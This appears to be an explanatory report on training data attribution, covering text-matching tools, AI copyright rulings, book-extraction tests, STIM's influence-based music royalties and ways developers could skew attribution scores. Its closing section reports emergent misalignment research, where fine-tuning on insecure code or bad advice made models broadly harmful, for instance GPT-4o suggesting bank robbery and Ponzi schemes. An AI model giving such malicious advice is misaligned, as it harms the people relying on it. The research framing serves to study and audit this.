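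Intuition can still be a good guide to what to test. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) describes an OLMo model that gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the wrong date in the fine-tuning examples, and Ai2 removed such dates from the fine-tuning data for its 32B model. A safety auditor investigates a model's errors in much the same way. The fine-tuning examples very plausibly caused the error, but Liu doesn't report retraining the first model without them, so this explanation remains untested.

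Researchers need a method other than text matching to find out how much documents shaped a model's behaviour. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of where a model's social reasoning comes from. The team had access to Ai2's open training data and chose influence functions.

A long, distinctive match is useful to a copyright claimant even without a causal estimate, because it suggests that the model has memorised the text. The search could also be uncomfortable for developers because, as Liu and colleagues warn, it makes copyrighted, personal and toxic material in the training data easier to find.

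### Paraphrases, translations and stock phrases

Changing a few words breaks a word-for-word match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed item. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another tracing method, HST. Renaming broke each snippet into short matching pieces that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first. A programmer whose code a model had lightly rewritten would have the same difficulty tracing it.

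BM25 tolerates changes in word order and small edits, but paraphrasing greatly lowered its precision and recall in the *FASTTRACK* (2024) tests. BM25 also doesn't account for the meaning of the shared words. For a query about a media company's monthly audience, it ranked a correct text first, a text that contradicted the query second, and an unrelated text third.

A word-for-word search can't connect an answer to a source in another language unless the two share a name or a quotation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran OLMoTrace on OLMo 2's answers to moral questions in English and other languages and found little overlap with the training data in any of these languages. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decision, presumably in part because the decision is much shorter than the reasoning. The low overlap is evidence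 against extensive copying, but it doesn't show how the model learned its moral judgements from its training data. The search would also miss any trait that training data can pass on without a visible trace in the text.

Stock phrases cause the opposite problem by producing meaningless matches. If words occurred at random, a phrase with a frequency product of 10⁻¹⁰ would appear about 460 times in 4.6 trillion tokens, while one with a product of 10⁻¹⁵ would almost certainly not appear. Real language is far more repetitive, so even a long match can be a coincidence. OLMoTrace also keeps the rarest matches in each answer, even if they are common phrases, so it will usually highlight something.

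In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The model invented two jobs for him, including one at Anthropic. OlmoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about someone else, and none of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with Willison.

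## What courts have accepted as proof of copying

In the AI copyright cases decided by December 2026, claimants proved copying with training records, side-by-side comparisons and simple prompts. No reported decision seems to have relied on an influence function or any other training data attribution method.

### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, a claimant must own the copyright and show that the defendant actually copied her work and that the result is substantially similar to the work's original parts. Two people who independently write the same tune don't infringe each other's rights. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the work and a likeness that chance doesn't explain.

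Ross, the legal research start-up in *Thomson Reuters v Ross*, trained its search tool on memos full of legal questions. Thomson Reuters argued that the questions came from its headnotes, short summaries of points in court opinions. The judge compared 2,830 questions with both the headnotes and the opinions. A question may resemble a headnote only because both describe the same opinion, so the opinion works as a control. The judge found strong circumstantial evidence that the questions copied 2,243 headnotes, or 79%, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that an appeals court has since ruled against Ross too, while stressing that this was not a generative AI case.

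An influence score could help prove actual copying by making coincidence unlikely, but anyone who can calculate one has the training data and can search it for the work. Claimants without the data are in a much worse position. *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma* (Morgante, 2025) describes this problem in connection with a group of authors whose direct infringement claim a federal judge dismissed in August 2025.

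The attribution score has no bearing on substantial similarity, which depends on comparing the two works. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a US judge in *Tremblay v OpenAI* rejected the claim that every output of a model trained on the plaintiffs' books infringes their rights.

An exception may still protect a defendant who copied. US judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the copied work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. EU law allows copying for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), but owners can opt out of commercial mining. Influence scores could be relevant to the market effect if they showed that a model competes with an author because it trained on her books.

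Attribution methods could matter most for damages. A US claimant can ask for her losses plus the profits attributable to the infringement, and someone has to work out which profits those are. She can avoid that calculation by choosing statutory damages, which are normally $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

### GEMA v OpenAI: nine songs and a few questions

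GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of each song, then for the chorus and the first two verses. ChatGPT answered without searching the web, and the lawyers compared its answers with the original lyrics.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour against OpenAI. The court held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025) that comparing a work with a model's answer to a simple prompt can prove that the model has memorised the work. OpenAI did not dispute that the song lyrics at issue were in its training data. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court found the lyrics too long and complex for the model to have reproduced them by chance.

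The court held that a model's parameters can contain a copy of the lyrics even if nobody can identify a separate block of data that holds it, so GEMA didn't have to find the lyrics inside the model. The court treated both the copy in the parameters and the copy in the model's answer as infringements.

The answers were altered versions of the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had also configured some of the chatbots to act as lyrics experts that could reproduce every song correctly and in full, which arguably invited the copying. The court still considered the prompts simple and held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the answers.

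The Munich Regional Court accepted that the exception for text and data mining covers copies made while assembling the training data, but held that it does not cover copies made in training the model, so OpenAI could not rely on it (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

The court ordered OpenAI to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from doing so. It also held OpenAI liable for damages but did not set the amount. An influence score could in theory help divide the earnings. German courts often avoid that calculation by awarding the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed. An appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

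In July 2026 the same regional court ruled against Suno, a US company whose model generates music, over six German songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges heard evidence from research on extracting training data and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. They found infringement in the training, the model, the offering of the model and the songs it generated. Because the training took place in the United States, they spent 30 pages on fair use, but decided no exception applied. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that the court ordered Suno to pay damages.

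An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Getty v Stability AI: influence without a copy

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over it. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The court therefore never decided whether training on the photographs was lawful, as the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out.

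In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Its only ground was that making the model had involved copying Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, but held that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point. Getty conceded that the model did not store its photographs.

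The ruling is a problem for anyone who hopes to use influence as proof of copying. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge noted evidence that Stability had trained the model on Getty's works, and accepted that exposure to the photographs had changed the model's parameters. But she held that these "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Even a perfect influence score for every photograph would only have proved what she already accepted, and Getty would still have lost.

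An expert explained that the model could not store every training image, because the full dataset took up about 220 terabytes and the model only 3.44 gigabytes. That doesn't rule out storing some of them. The dataset was about 64,000 times larger than the model, so the model could still have had room for one image in 64,000. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) describes experiments in which Stable Diffusion reproduced parts of its training images, including well-known paintings. Because of Getty's concession, the judge didn't have to decide whether the model had memorised any of the photographs in dispute.

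The parties also agreed on a technical primer, quoted in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025). According to the primer, one training image has only a limited effect on the parameters because its gradient competes with those of the other images in the batch. This comes close to an argument about attribution, but it describes training in general and doesn't measure the influence of any particular photograph.

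The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because only GEMA, the Munich claimant, argued that the model contained its works. It submitted the model's answers as evidence that the lyrics were in it. In London, Getty conceded that the model did not contain its images. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

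### Bartz v Anthropic: how the books were acquired

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude, but did not allege that Claude's output infringed their rights. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. But he held that it had no right to download pirated books and keep them in a permanent library, whether or not it later used them for training.

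Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that Anthropic had stored more than 7 million pirated books and settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Payment depended on whether a book was on a list of downloaded files, and the amount was the same whether or not the book had any measurable influence on Claude.

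Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v Meta*. He took the harm to authors more seriously than Alsup had. As Stober and Dornis explain, he thought that large numbers of AI-written books could shrink the market for human-written ones and so defeat a fair use defence. The authors lost because they had offered no evidence of that harm.

### Measuring how easily a book comes out

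GEMA's questions worked because ChatGPT readily gave the lyrics. Researchers use a more systematic extraction test on models whose parameters are public. They give the model a short passage from a book, often 50 tokens, and calculate the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. They do this by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each correct token, so they don't have to generate any text.

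Small differences per token matter a great deal:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ |

To have a 50% chance of producing the whole passage, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.986. It would hardly ever give such high probabilities to ordinary prose it had not memorised.

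Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing 50-token passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The figure for an older Llama model of similar size was 4.4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead claimant against Meta, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%. Most of the models they tested had memorised little of most books.

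These differences make it hard to generalise from one book or model to another. Stober and Dornis cite earlier research in which larger models memorised two to five times as much as smaller ones from the same family. Text was also easier to extract if it appeared often in the training data or if the prompt was longer.

An extraction test can miss a text that a model has memorised if nobody has found the right prompt. It can also overstate memorisation if the text is predictable. For example, a model can continue a list of the months without having memorised any particular calendar. Stober and Dornis describe research in which different measures of memorisation, including one that compares models trained with and without the text, often disagreed.

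Extraction also avoids the problem that duplicates cause for attribution scores. Copyright protects the book, not a particular file, so if the model reproduces a long passage, the book's author doesn't need to show which website the text came from.

### When does a model contain a copy?

US courts have not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work it has memorised, although more than a hundred AI copyright lawsuits are pending. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model as a copy only if it is "straightforward to extract" the work from it.

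Lemley and Cooper begin with how models store text. A model's parameters hold statistical relationships, and the same prompt can lead to different answers, so a memorised novel is unlike a file on a disk, which always opens to the same words. They say that neither the US statute nor earlier cases settle whether something that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. They expect judges to take a functional approach and ask what someone can get out of the model.

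This prediction seems plausible because US law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, with the help of a machine if necessary, so it makes sense to ask how much help they need. Text that GEMA could extract with plain questions would probably count as a copy. It is less clear how a judge would treat a passage that takes 50 tokens of the book and 194 attempts to extract. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of Harry Potter but not of *Sandman Slim*, even if Meta trained it on both.

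Lemley and Cooper themselves call the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper led the Llama extraction study, which Lemley co-wrote.

Stober and Dornis think the focus on resemblance misses much of how training uses a work. Data mining looks for facts or patterns, such as the key of a song. A generative model learns to produce things that look or sound like its training data, so it uses the creative expression that copyright protects. On this view, the developer has used a song whether or not the model can reproduce it. They also point out that a close reproduction is good evidence of memorisation, but its absence doesn't rule memorisation out.

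The Munich court agreed with them that the data mining exception does not cover training a model that memorises lyrics. Their wider argument, that using a work's expression in training is itself an infringement, has had less success in the United States, where Judges Alsup and Chhabria both found the training itself to be fair use. If that argument succeeded, the developer would be liable for every work in the dataset, and a claimant would need the list of works more than their attribution scores, even though attribution can detect a work's effect on outputs that don't resemble it.

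### Attribution scores as evidence

Meta, the defendant in *Kadrey*, offered the closest thing to attribution evidence in these cases. It cited an expert who found that a single book changed its model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which Meta called no different from noise. Meta used this finding to argue that individual books had no value as training data. The finding concerns the model's general ability, not whether a book influenced a particular answer.

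Claimants' experts have used less direct methods. In July 2026, the defendants in a case involving the AI company Mosaic asked a judge to exclude a witness who had asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorised certain works, according to Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026). In August, authors in a California case, possibly the same one, defended an expert who had used a language model to judge whether another model had memorised their works and styles, as Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports.

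An influence score would probably face similar objections. US federal judges consider whether an expert's method is testable and has a known error rate, and whether other specialists accept it. Removal tests have mostly involved small models and groups of training examples, so nobody can give a reliable error rate for the claim that one song influenced one output of a large commercial model.

Training data attribution may help defendants more than claimants, because removing one work from a very large dataset usually changes the model little. Claimants could reply that the developer copied far more than one work. In a class action like *Bartz*, the relevant experiment would be to remove all half a million books at once.

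## Royalties by measured influence: STIM's licence for AI music

In September 2025 the Swedish collecting society STIM launched a licence under which AI companies pay for songs partly according to how much each one influenced the music their models generate. STIM licenses music on behalf of more than 100,000 members and distributes the money to them. Because the licence gives AI companies permission to use the songs, nobody has to prove copying, as GEMA had to in Munich, and attribution is needed only to divide the payments.

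Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, was the first company to take the licence. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, the licence requires "neutral, third-party attribution technology", and STIM's preferred provider is Sureel.

### How the licence divides the money

The licence allows a company to copy songs, train a model on them, and let users generate music and release it on streaming services. It covers both the compositions and the recordings. Stim began with songwriters and publishers it had asked individually, and with recordings from rights holders in Cora Music. A company needs a new licence to retrain its model or train it further.

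Companies pay a "mix of licensing fees and revenue shares", Stim's Simon Gozzi told Euronews, and rights holders also receive something upfront for training (Desmarais, in *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*).

Stim divides the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence, and the payment for generated music according to each work's measured influence. Suppose the licence covers 1,000 works and a company pays 100,000 kronor for training and another 100,000 for generated music. Every work earns 100 kronor from the training payment. From the second payment, a work with 2% of the measured influence earns 2,000 kronor, and a work with no measured influence earns nothing.

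The choice between these rules could affect which creators take part. In the economic model in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), equal shares kept creators supplying data even if they contributed little, while shares weighted by contribution could drive some of them out.

To divide the output payment, Stim needs data from the AI company. Stim's *License for AI services* explains that the company must hire an attribution provider that Stim approves, find out which recordings influenced the generated music and by how much, and send Stim the results. For now, Stim wants these analyses every month, partly to evaluate the technology.

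Stim calls attribution a "relatively new and untested method". Where attribution "does not provide a reliable basis", Stim will divide the output payment according to how the AI service used the works in its training data, which doesn't require estimating what influenced a particular output. But Stim's description of this fallback gives no threshold for reliability, so a songwriter can't tell in advance which method will set her royalty.

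### What the pilot has reported

As of December 2026, neither Stim nor Sureel seems to have published how much the pilot paid songwriters or how accurate its attributions were. Stim said at launch that Sureel could trace each output back to the works that influenced it. To support that claim, Sureel would need something like a removal test.

Sureel says little in public about its method. Warner Music Group (2026) says Sureel creates "AI DNA" for every work by breaking it into component parts and tracing how AI models use them. That description could fit a measure of either influence or resemblance.

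Sureel has also become harder to call neutral since June 2026, when Warner, one of the largest owners of music rights, agreed to buy it. Warner says Sureel will remain a standalone platform, but Sureel helps decide how much each song earns, and it would belong to a company with songs of its own.

In July 2026 two organisations of independent publishers, IMPEL and IMPF, announced a trial in which their members will test Sureel on selected music. IMPF (2026) quotes its president as saying the trial should show what the technology "can and can't do". Sureel's founder, Tamay Aykut, said publishers "shouldn't have to take anyone's word for it". The announcement includes no accuracy figures.

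Stim has meanwhile prepared for a larger licence. In May 2026, its members voted to create a separate category for AI rights. From June, Stim could license a work for AI only if its creator had approved that particular work (Stim, 2026).

Another collecting society, Canada's SOCAN, is working with Musical AI on consent, attribution and reporting tools, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026). Some firms split payments by each owner's share of the dataset instead of measuring influence. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide among them.

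### Songs that score high for almost every output

Even a provider that measured influence well would have to deal with global influence, the part of a recording's score that stays the same whatever the model generates.

Han and colleagues showed in November 2026 how to separate this part of a score from the rest. They first standardise the scores, so that for each output the scores of all training clips have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then split each clip's score into three parts:

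- The global part is the clip's average score over all outputs.
- The group part is how far its average within a group of similar outputs lies above or below the global part.
- The specific part is whatever remains for the individual output.

For example, suppose a song scores 3, 3, 1 and 1 on four outputs in two groups:

| | Output 1, group A | Output 2, group A | Output 3, group B | Output 4, group B |
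|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Global part | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Group part | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Specific part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The song matters more for group A than for group B, but it has no particular connection to any one output. If the scores were 4, 2, 1 and 1, the global and group parts would stay the same, and the specific parts would be +1, −1, 0 and 0.

A society can't simply subtract the global part and pay for the rest. The group and specific parts are differences from averages, so they add up to zero over all outputs. If every output earned the same amount and payments followed these parts exactly, each song's gains and losses would cancel and its owner would earn nothing. The society would have to ignore the negative parts or pay only the top-ranked songs for each output, and either rule would favour some owners over others.

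### How large the three parts are

Han and colleagues measure the size of each part by squaring its scores and adding them up. In the example, the squared scores total 20. The global part accounts for 16, or 80%, and the group part for the other 4.

They applied the split to MusicGen and InspireMusic, two music generators that they fine-tuned in two sizes each. These are the shares, in per cent, for one size of each generator:

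| Method | Global, MusicGen-S | Group, MusicGen-S | Specific, MusicGen-S | Global, InspireMusic-1.5B | Group, InspireMusic-1.5B | Specific, InspireMusic-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 13.5 | 23.9 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 17.3 | 17.6 |
| Plain gradient product | 10.6 | 21.2 | 68.2 | 40.3 | 11.8 | 47.9 |
| LoGra | 5.9 | 7.3 | 86.8 | 13.4 | 10.1 | 76.5 |
| TRAK | 3.2 | 3.8 | 93.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 91.6 |
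| Random scores | 0.2 | 2 | 98 | 0.2 | 2 | 98 |

LoGra is an influence-function method that compresses gradients so that it can run on large models. Under all the methods, the global and group shares were larger than chance would produce, but they varied widely between methods. On InspireMusic-1.5B, the global share was 65% under TracIn and less than 4% under TRAK, so the choice of attribution provider could affect a songwriter's royalties more than anything about her song.

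Purely random scores would have an even higher specific share than TRAK's, because noise also differs from output to output. TRAK's high share therefore doesn't show that TRAK is good at finding the sources of individual outputs.

### Deleting the top clips at each level

Han and colleagues therefore tested each part by deletion. They removed the 3,000 clips (10% of the data) with the highest scores at one level, fine-tuned the generator again, and compared the result with a generator fine-tuned after removing 3,000 random clips. They scored the clips with two methods, the plain gradient product and TRAK, and needed 25 deletion sets for each: one for the global part, 12 for groups of outputs and 12 for individual prompts.

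They measured how likely the new model was to produce the original outputs. For the global part, they averaged the change over all 480 outputs. For a group, they subtracted the average change in the other groups, and for a prompt, the change in other outputs from the same group. The table shows the results for TRAK, in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood per token:

| Level deleted | MusicGen-S | MusicGen-L | InspireMusic-Base | InspireMusic-1.5B |
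|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | −3.42 | −2.42 | −16.79 | −18.84 |
| Group | −3.13 | −2.48 | −10.48 | −9.98 |
| Specific | −7.23 | −3.21 | −23.12 | −11.80 |

A value of −7.23 means the probability of each token fell by about 0.7% more than in the comparison. All 24 results were negative, including the 12 smaller ones for the plain gradient product. Deleting the top clips for one group always had the largest negative effect on that group in MusicGen-S, and did so for 10 of the 12 groups in InspireMusic-Base.

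This is good evidence that all three parts reflect real effects of training. Deleting the clips that scored highest on the global part clearly damaged InspireMusic-1.5B, even though that part made up less than 4% of TRAK's scores on the model, so it can't be dismissed as an error in the scores. As with any removal test, though, we can learn little about single clips from the results.

### Why some clips have global influence

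Earlier studies attributed high scores across many outputs to large gradients. Many methods multiply the gradient on a training clip by the gradient on the output. If one clip's gradient points in the same direction as another's but is ten times as long, that clip scores ten times as high on every output.

Han and colleagues found little support for this explanation in their models. The rank correlation between a clip's global part and the length of its gradient was at most 0.18 for every method except TracIn, where it reached 0.32. Scaling all gradients to the same length, a common remedy, changed almost nothing, lowering the global share on InspireMusic-1.5B from 40.3% to 40.1%.

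The direction of the gradient mattered more. The gradients on different outputs share a common direction, and clips whose gradients point the same way tend to have a high global part. For TRAK, the rank correlation between this alignment and the global part was between 0.52 and 0.62. For the plain gradient product it was close to 1, largely because of how that method defines a score. One plausible reading is that these clips teach the model something it uses in nearly all its music, although the study doesn't identify what.

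On that reading, the clips' owners should receive some money, but it is unclear which payment it should come from. Han and colleagues suggest that money for the global part is more like a general payment for training than a royalty on a particular output. STIM already makes a training payment and divides it equally. Nobody outside Sureel seems to know whether its scores contain a global part. If they do, the owners of a few recordings would receive extra money from the payment for outputs because their recordings were generally useful.

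The group part is harder to interpret. Each group contains outputs whose scores follow similar patterns, and the groups hardly match musical genres. Two outputs in the same group shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Grouping the outputs by genre instead changed about half of the top 50 clips for the specific part with the simplest gradient methods, and 20–36% with the other methods. A royalty based on the specific part would therefore depend on how someone chose to group the outputs.

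### How a developer could lower its bill

A licence like Stim's also gives the AI company a reason to influence the scores. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could do this by changing how it trains its model but not the attribution tool.

They started from the idea that a model has small gradients on text it has learned well and large gradients on text it has learned badly, so gradient-based scores should shift towards the badly learned text. TRAK, for example, multiplies each score by one minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If further training raises that probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the factor drops from 0.3 to 0.1 and the score falls by two thirds, other things being equal. Training more on an author's book could therefore reduce her royalty.

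The researchers trained a small language model on 20 books from Project Gutenberg. They treated 15 as books whose authors must be paid and five as free for the company to use, and repeated the experiment with five different choices of free books. For each of 1,000 points in the generated text, the attribution method picked the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores, and each example was assigned an equal share of the money. The company kept any share assigned to a free book.

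They then trained the model further on the paid books. In two other versions, they also made it unlearn the free books, by raising its loss on them. Here is what the authors received from each dollar:

| Model | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Correct next characters, authors' books | Books the judge recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Further training | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
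| Further training and mild unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Further training and stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

GPT-4o picked the book that each generated passage sounded most like. It picked the right book more often after every change, even though the authors earned less. Under TRAK, the worst-hit author's share fell from 13 cents to 1 cent. In a separate demonstration with only two scripts, the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but TRAK moved most of George Lucas's share to *Romeo and Juliet*.

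Keating and colleagues describe both steps as ordinary operations that a company could defend on technical grounds. That defence is convincing for further training, which by itself cost the authors only 5 to 7 cents, but less so for unlearning, which caused most of the loss under TRAK. A company may have good reasons to unlearn private or dangerous text, but it would struggle to explain why its model had to unlearn free novels. An auditor could also detect the unlearning by checking whether the model had become unusually bad at predicting those novels.

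The model's accuracy on unseen text from the authors' books also fell, from 68.1% to 48.4% in the version that saved the most money, and a company that sells a model might not accept that loss. The judge's score measures only whether a passage sounds like a particular book, so it doesn't show that the writing was as good. The model was also small, with about 11 million parameters, and predicted text one character at a time. Nobody has shown that the same changes work on a large language model or a music generator, though the researchers plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They don't argue that every form of payment by attribution has this weakness.

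Stim's terms offer some protection because further training requires a new licence, which gives Stim a chance to ask what the company is doing and why. The company would also have little incentive to change the scores if it owed rights holders a fixed share of its revenue regardless of them, since changing them would only move money between songwriters. Equal division is safer still, and in this experiment it would have given the authors 75 cents of each dollar, slightly more than attribution did before anyone interfered with the model.

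### Paying by catalogue

Scoring whole catalogues, such as everything by one artist or label, instead of individual songs avoids some of these problems. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes this, along with a rule for deciding how far to trust the scores.

Scoring whole catalogues rather than single songs makes the measurement easier to check. A developer can't retrain a model without each song in turn, but it may be able to do so for each catalogue. Duplicates also cause fewer problems. If ten copies of a song belong to the same catalogue, removing the catalogue removes all ten, so it doesn't matter how the method divides credit among them.

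Under the proposal, each owner receives a fixed fee plus a royalty:

payment = fixed fee + ρ × (attribution score × revenue).

The royalty rate ρ depends on how informative the scores are for that catalogue:

ρ = I / α, where I = Cov(measured score, true contribution) / Var(measured score).

I is 1 if the scores track the true contribution perfectly and 0 if they carry no information about it. α measures how much the owner dislikes unpredictable income, and the formula limits the royalty rate ρ to between 0 and 1. If the true contributions vary as much as the noise in the scores, I is 0.5, and an owner with α = 2 gets a royalty rate of 25%. If the contributions vary only a twentieth as much as the noise, I is about 0.05, the rate is 2.4%, and the fixed fee makes up most of her payment.

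Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a company that only wanted to maximise its profit would always offer owners a fixed fee instead of using this rule, because it would have to compensate them for the risk that a royalty brings. The rule makes sense only if the company or a regulator also wants payments to reflect contributions.

To apply the rule to current attribution methods, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a music and sound generator, on 22 artists' catalogues. They retrained it 22 times, leaving out one catalogue each time, and recorded how the loss changed on 200 generated pieces. They compared these changes with scores from EK-FAC influence functions and D-TRAK. At most one of the 22 catalogues had scores accurate enough to make a royalty better than a fixed fee, and with α = 2 none did. The researchers estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to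 improve 25- to 40-fold to close half the gap between current and perfect attribution.

A second test used 100 artists and a model that writes melodies and chords as symbols. No catalogue passed under either LoGra or TRAK.

EK-FAC and D-TRAK ranked the catalogues about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. A factor common to all catalogues would cancel if a society divided a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, but if a contract multiplied the raw score by revenue, royalties would differ about 1,000-fold depending on the method. Errors of sign wouldn't cancel in either case, and both methods made them. EK-FAC's scores tended to fall as the true contribution rose for six of the 22 catalogues, and D-TRAK's did the same for three.

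Under the proposal, Stim could decide when to use its fallback rule by measuring how well the scores predict the effect of leaving out a catalogue, and relying on them only as far as that accuracy justifies. A fixed fee would also protect authors from the manipulation that Keating and colleagues describe, because it doesn't depend on the scores, but the royalty part would still be exposed.

The proposal assumes that no work belongs to two catalogues, which is unrealistic for songs. Stim asks all co-authors for consent before it includes a work. A song by three writers would belong to three catalogues, so leaving out one writer's catalogue would also remove part of the other two.

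Zhang and colleagues also show that owners could gain by manipulating the scores. If an owner reports scores with the same average as the real ones but less variation, her expected income stays the same and her risk falls. No contract of this form can prevent that, so they recommend that someone other than the owner, such as an auditor or a collecting society, oversee the scoring. Warner's purchase of Sureel makes this a practical concern, because Warner's publishing arm has more than a million copyrights.

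## Which bad examples make a fine-tuned model broadly misaligned

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad data makes a model broadly harmful, is well suited to training data attribution. The training sets contain only a few thousand examples, so researchers can repeatedly delete some of them and retrain the model.

### How narrow data causes broad harm

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

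*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced this and found the same effect with bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made the fine-tuned models misaligned, but correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

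To find out why, the researchers compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network computes for each token. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for the purpose, to break the activations down into 2.1 million directions. The direction that most strongly controlled misalignment responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers.

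Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful one, so training on bad advice strengthens the malicious character and makes its other behaviour more likely too.

This doesn't explain which examples matter most. Every answer in such a dataset is bad, so reading the data won't help an auditor much.

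### EleutherAI's experiment

In September 2026, the non-profit lab EleutherAI published a large retraining study of this question, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). It used three of OpenAI's datasets, which contain bad advice on cars, careers and education. The researchers trained on 5,900 examples from each dataset and kept 100 for evaluation. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2. Fine-tuning took one pass through the data, or about 370 updates, and changed only a small set of added parameters.

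The researchers then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each. Some were about its opinions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and others were requests for help, for example with a pan of burning oil. A second language model, Qwen 3 32B, rated each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9, and the researchers counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned. After training on bad career advice, about 45% were misaligned.

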